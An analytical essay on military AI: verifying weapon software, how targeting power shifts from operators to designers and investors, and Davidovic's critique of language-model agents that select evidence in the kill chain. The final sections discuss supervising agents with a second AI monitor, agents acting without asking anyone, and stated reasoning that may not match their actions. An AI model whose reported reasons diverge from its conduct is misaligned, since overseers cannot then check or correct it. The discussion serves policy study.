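Inspection is difficult mainly because a state can change a weapon's software before inspectors arrive, not because there are too many weapons to check. Suppose a state has 1,000 drones, 50 of which carry forbidden software. Inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. But with a day's warning, the state could reinstall the permitted version on all 50 and restore the forbidden one after the inspectors left.

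A partial remedy is to register each approved version of the software by its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the program that changes if anyone alters it. Inspectors could compare fingerprints without reading the program. This would matter to governments such as Turkey's, which put on record that nothing in the September text requires states to share source code or training data. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the software has not changed. Someone both sides trust would first have to test the approved version, and a state could still load a different one in wartime.

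Records of each attack would help more, provided that the weapon sent them back before it exploded and that jamming did not prevent this. Investigators could then see what the sensors detected and whether a person approved the strike. This is roughly what "traceable" would have required, so the deletion in September removed the part of the text most useful for checking compliance. (Poor verification need not rule out a treaty. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, but armies also have little reason to break it.)

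Wreckage is harder to conceal than software, as the V2U drones found without modems showed. A treaty could require any weapon that searches for targets to carry a working communications link to an operator, and investigators could check the debris for one. Finding a link would show that an operator could have approved the attack, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had.

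## How power moves from operators to designers: the cases compared

The agreed Geneva text does not require weapons to be traceable, so the best evidence of who decided what in a strike still comes from inquiries, leaks and court papers. The table summarizes this evidence for four of the cases. The Lavender column relies on officers' accounts that the Israeli military disputes.

| | Patriot, 2003 | Lavender | Ukrainian drones | Claude at the Pentagon |
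|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the categories | The US Army and its contractor, Raytheon | Data scientists, and commanders who defined "militant" | Firms, using the ministry's footage | Anthropic trained the model; the Pentagon decides what to ask it |
| Who set the threshold | The same, through the matching criteria | Commanders, who lowered it when targets ran short | Probably the firms | The Pentagon |
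| Time for review | About a minute, given the speed of the supposed missile | 20 seconds by one account, with no enemy deadline | Seconds, or none once the link fails | Up to the Pentagon |
| Who controls updates | Raytheon, under army contracts | Not public | Firms, which retrain quickly | Anthropic supplies new models; the Pentagon tests them |
| Who sets the terms of use | The army | The army | The ministry | Disputed |
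| What the operator could refuse | To fire, at the risk of being hit | A name, though superiors wanted more | To launch or to mark a target | Not public |

In the first three cases the operators could refuse to attack, but they could not change what the system classified as a target, and most had no way to discover that it was classifying things wrongly.

### One choice, thousands of attacks

A single design choice governs every later attack, but each operator sees only a few of the results. In a hypothetical case, 200 officers each review 50 targets. Someone has labelled policemen as fighters in the training data, which adds 3 wrong names to every 100. This puts 300 people on the lists by mistake. Each officer sees only one or two of them on average, which is too few to reveal a pattern, and an officer who catches two corrects only 2 of the 300 errors.

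*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of accidents involving American military software, cites an analysis of aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the earliest stage of design. The Pentagon usually bought software in a fixed sequence, from specification to testing, so soldiers first tried it after changes had become slow and expensive. John Hawley, an expert on the Patriot missile system, recalls an early interface so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

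The danger to the Tornado was also known in advance. *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who says operational testing had shown that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it.

Designers also choose which problems to leave to the operator. Igor Cherepinsky of the helicopter maker Sikorsky, quoted by Breaking Defense, said that when designers don't know how to automate something, "we just hand the control back to the human being." He added that the human may have no chance of success.

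Some faults are nobody's choice. The F/A-18 shot down in 2003 apparently looked like a ballistic missile because several Patriot radars close together were following it, and their pulses combined into a false track. The designers could hardly have been expected to foresee this.

Operators can regain some influence if engineers have to listen to them. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with a program written by its own software unit, Kessel Run. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the engineers consulted its users and fixed it within 12 hours. But an officer who approves targets may never learn that a name was wrong, and so never report it, whereas a planner notices at once when a schedule won't load.

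### Do the companies gain the power?

If the early decisions matter most, the companies that make those decisions may be gaining power over the armies they supply. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, also examines the investors behind the new weapons companies.

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them at a large profit within about ten years. Most of the companies disappoint. Schwarz cites an estimate that 6 per cent of deals produce 60 per cent of the returns, and says most funds aim to get back three to five times what they invested. A fund that put $1 million into each of 100 companies and wanted $300 million back would need about $30 million from each of its six best, or 30 times its money. To get back $500 million, it would need 50 times its money from each.

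A weapons company can hardly grow that fast if a ministry spends years on a specification, so its investors have a reason to change how ministries buy weapons. Schwarz argues that they are doing so through lobbying, legislation and stories about future wars. She describes an "inverted hierarchy" in which industry sets the pace and government follows. Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy defence secretary, said at an event held by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", though she made an exception for the law and the Constitution.

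This shows what investors want more clearly than what they have obtained, since an official can repeat a slogan without letting a company choose a match threshold. Venture investment in defence is also still small compared with military budgets. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* cites an estimate of $31 billion for 2024, about 1 per cent of the world's military spending that year.

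The pressure to grow could still affect targeting. A company that must impress investors every 12 to 18 months has a reason to exaggerate its product's accuracy, and a commander misled by the exaggeration will misjudge the risk of each strike.

*Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War* (Schwarz, 2026) describes how Ukrainian brigades can buy directly from manufacturers. Schwarz regards this market as dangerous because testing a product in battle raises a company's value and makes its investors depend on the war. But a brigade that can switch to another manufacturer has an influence over designers that Patriot crews never had, though the civilians near its targets have none because they are not customers.

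A better argument that the companies have power is that armies may come to depend on them. Opinio Juris' *Platforms on the Frontline* (2025) warns that once a handful of companies own the software that runs an army's equipment and operations, the army will struggle to reverse the arrangement. The Pentagon had apparently not reached that point in 2026, since it expected to replace Claude within months. If the switch had taken five years, the Pentagon would have found Anthropic's restrictions much harder to resist.

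### Do commanders and governments gain it?

Governments specify the weapons, choose the suppliers and often control the data, as Ukraine's ministry does with its combat footage. The army, as the buyer, was partly responsible even for the Patriot's faults. *Machine Failing* quotes an earlier finding by congressional auditors that the army went ahead with production despite major problems found in testing.

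A supplier's design only partly determines how a weapon is used, because the military that buys it also decides. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the US Army's Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technologies in very different ways.

A ministry can specify a weapon without understanding what it has asked for. It may demand 95 per cent accuracy but let the company decide which vehicles to use in the test. The ministry then believes it has made a choice that the company made.

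The cases differ in who could change the system at short notice without anyone's permission. With Lavender, commanders could change the threshold. With a Ukrainian guidance module, the firm's engineers could change what it recognises, at least until the ministry tested it again. Nobody at the Patriot battery could redesign the classification software. Anthropic could not alter a Claude model already installed at the Pentagon, and the Pentagon could replace the model but not retrain it.

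On this evidence, governments hold more of the power than companies do, except where software changes faster than officials can check it. Operators have lost power in either case, but they can still take the blame. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Investigators found that the design of the ship's touch-screen controls had made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but the organisations that had developed the software did not have to answer for it. Similarly, the official report on the *Vincennes* refers to the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis.

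### Is any of this new?

A sceptic could reply that every complex weapon reflects its makers' choices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that the United States and other countries have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for decades. Bächle and Bareis observe that people insist on human control less strongly for landmines than for autonomous weapons, though landmines can be just as harmful. A landmine's designer also chooses the weight that sets it off, and that choice governs every explosion.

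The sceptic is right that the mechanism is old, but software extends it. The designer of an artillery shell fixes the size of the blast and the gunner chooses where it lands, whereas the designer of recognition software also partly decides whom or what the weapon hits. A soldier can understand a trigger weight of 10 kilograms but cannot understand a trained classifier in the same way. A mine also keeps the same trigger for as long as it works, while an engineer can change a drone's target profile after the lawyers have approved it. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants certification that would expose design choices before the government awards a contract. This would help with software nobody can understand, but each later update would need certifying too.

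Small changes may also not seem new because people have grown used to earlier ones. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, explain how this could happen. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour. Fundamental norms, such as respect for human rights, concern what is morally right, and states usually debate them in public. Procedural norms, such as how quickly a crew should respond, concern what works within an organisation.

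Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can shape fundamental norms as well as put them into practice, which is the role most scholars assume they have. An army adopts a procedure because it is efficient, then trains people in it until it becomes the usual way of doing things. In time, officials and the public come to see it as right, and they interpret the fundamental norm to fit. Because the procedure looks technical, people may never debate it. Bode and Huelss also note that human decisions might be "pushed back to the programming stage", and that practice will probably determine how far.

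Their main example is American drone strikes. The United States came to treat killing suspected militants abroad as routine without any new treaty permitting it, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat. This fits their account but does not prove it. The strikes may have made voters more accepting, or presidents may have ordered them because voters already approved. Polls from before the first strikes would help distinguish between these explanations.

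The historical evidence for Bode and Huelss's argument is mixed. Bode and Huelss (2017) mention unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War, which undermined rules that states had already agreed. But the use of a weapon can also lead states to ban it, as happened with poison gas after the First World War. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, Bode and Huelss (2022) contrast gas, which states regulated after armies had used it, with blinding lasers, which states banned before armies used them. Soldiers saw gas kill and blind others on their own side. A 20-second review leaves no such evidence, so it may be much more likely to become normal.

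If they are right, no one has to intend Lukes's third form of power, the power to shape what people accept. The Ukrainian ministry might count sending a drone to a map grid as the human decision simply because that is how its units work. Other armies could then cite the practice as an accepted form of human control.

### Agents that choose the evidence

In all the systems discussed so far, people fixed the categories before the attack, at least indirectly. A language-model agent can form new categories during an operation. It is a program in which a large language model plans steps toward a goal, uses tools such as databases and sensors, and revises its plan.

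Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that armies cannot justifiably use such agents, now or in the foreseeable future, to manage battles or fuse intelligence (combine reports from many sources into a single picture) in lethal operations. The "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The American military plans to use agents in this way. Its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, calls for developing agents that help manage battles and inform decisions at every stage "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Within days, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. Davidovic thinks language-model agents are the obvious, and perhaps the only,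 way to do this.

Much less is known about actual use. Davidovic describes Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors and can recommend actions. She says there is no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The reports that the military used Claude in the Iran war show that it uses language models, but they don't show that it lets an agent decide which evidence officers see.

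### Which truck is the hostage on?

In Davidovic's example, a commander tells an AI agent in plain language that a hostage is probably on one of several trucks and asks which one. With older software, somebody would have had to program that goal in advance. The agent searches all the sensor data, finds that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and reports a probable answer with its reasoning.

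Suppose that there are five trucks and the commander intends to attack the four without the hostage. Davidovic identifies four features of agents, and each could affect who dies:

- **Initiative.** The agent sends a drone to look again at one truck but not at the others, and stops when its confidence is high enough. It does not have to ask anyone first.
- **Interpretation.** It turns "find the hostage" into a search for blue cloth.
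- **Sub-goals.** It divides the search into smaller tasks and changes their order as the trucks move.
- **Memory.** It gives less weight to one camera because tree shade distorted the colours there earlier.

The result can depend heavily on whether the sightings are treated as independent, which the commander never considers. Suppose a camera detects blue on the hostage's truck 60 per cent of the time, and on any other truck 10 per cent of the time. If the three sightings are independent, the chance that the hostage is on that truck rises from 20 to 98 per cent. But if all three cameras filmed the same patch of blue from similar angles, they amount to one sighting, and the chance is only 60 per cent. Attacking the other four trucks then carries a 40 per cent risk of killing the hostage instead of 2 per cent.

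If the hostage dies, the explanation is how the agent counted three sightings, which may depend on what it had stored from earlier that day. Neither the commander's intention nor the developers' explains the death. The commander wanted the hostage alive, and the developers, who had never heard of these trucks, wanted a program that combines evidence well.

Davidovic starts from the modest standard that human judgment should be among the first things we would mention in explaining and justifying why one target was hit and not another. Which target is hit depends largely on how evidence is selected and combined, so she concludes that if an agent does this work, the remaining human judgment has little effect. She therefore considers such agents incompatible with the "context-appropriate human judgment and control" required by the December 2025 draft of the Geneva text. States adopted a looser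 version in September 2026, and a government could more easily claim to comply with it.

The commander's decision explains why anyone attacked the trucks at all. On Himmelreich's view, that is enough to make the commander answerable for the risk. Davidovic says that agents make it significantly harder, "if not impossible", to attribute responsibility for bad outcomes. She makes a good case that it becomes harder. To show that it becomes impossible, she would need to argue that nobody is answerable for choosing to rely on the agent.

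### Testing, supervision and the final decision

One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that people exercise their judgment earlier, when they develop and test the agent, and that many policies already count this as human control. She accepts that people need not decide every step, but argues that their judgment can be too far removed from the result to explain it. She thinks this is true of an agent that rewrites its own sub-goals and learns from each operation. The agent's memory also makes tests less informative, because after a week in the field it may treat the same evidence differently from the version that passed.

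Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this seriously because genuine oversight would satisfy at least some of those who demand human judgment. But nobody could follow every step an agent takes in sifting hundreds of feeds, so the supervisors would need a second AI system to monitor the first. They would then judge whether the software was working normally rather than whether the person on the screen was a fighter. Davidovic leaves open whether that could be enough.

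The most familiar objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man. A police officer had told her that someone resembling the man was nearby and that the man owned the right type of gun, but had left out a video that proved his alibi. Although the prosecutor signed the papers, the officer's selection of evidence explains the mistake.

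The comparison does not necessarily condemn ordinary intelligence work. Commanders have always relied on evidence that their staff selected, but a staff officer exercises human judgment and can be asked about it afterwards. If an agent replaces the whole staff, there may be no such person to ask.

The objection keeps some force when there is time to check the agent's reasons. In the truck example, the commander could ask whether the three sightings were independent, and an analyst could check the footage. These checks depend on the agent's stated reasons matching what it did, which isn't guaranteed with a language model. They would also be of little use to an officer with 20 seconds for each name.

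### Where the agent has to stop

Davidovic considers banning these agents from intelligence fusion and battle management, but rejects a ban as unrealistic because militaries and companies are already building them. Her objection is a prediction about politics, and she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. In the meantime, she wants governments to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it cannot work. She calls such approval "window dressing" that distracts from better protections.

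Her alternatives include tougher testing, in which people try to make the agent fail, and limits on how far human judgment may be removed from the outcome. She also wants some parts of the agent to follow fixed rules that the language model does not interpret.

This last proposal somewhat weakens her claim that the risk probably cannot be mitigated. A rule that the agent must consult a person when "confidence is low" still leaves the model to decide what counts as low. But engineers could write ordinary code that prevents the agent from discarding a source or passing on a target until a named analyst approves that step. The agent would be slower, and the analyst would need time and independent evidence for the approval to be a real check. The people who specify and design the agent would decide how many of these stops to include, and anyone who controls its updates could remove them.
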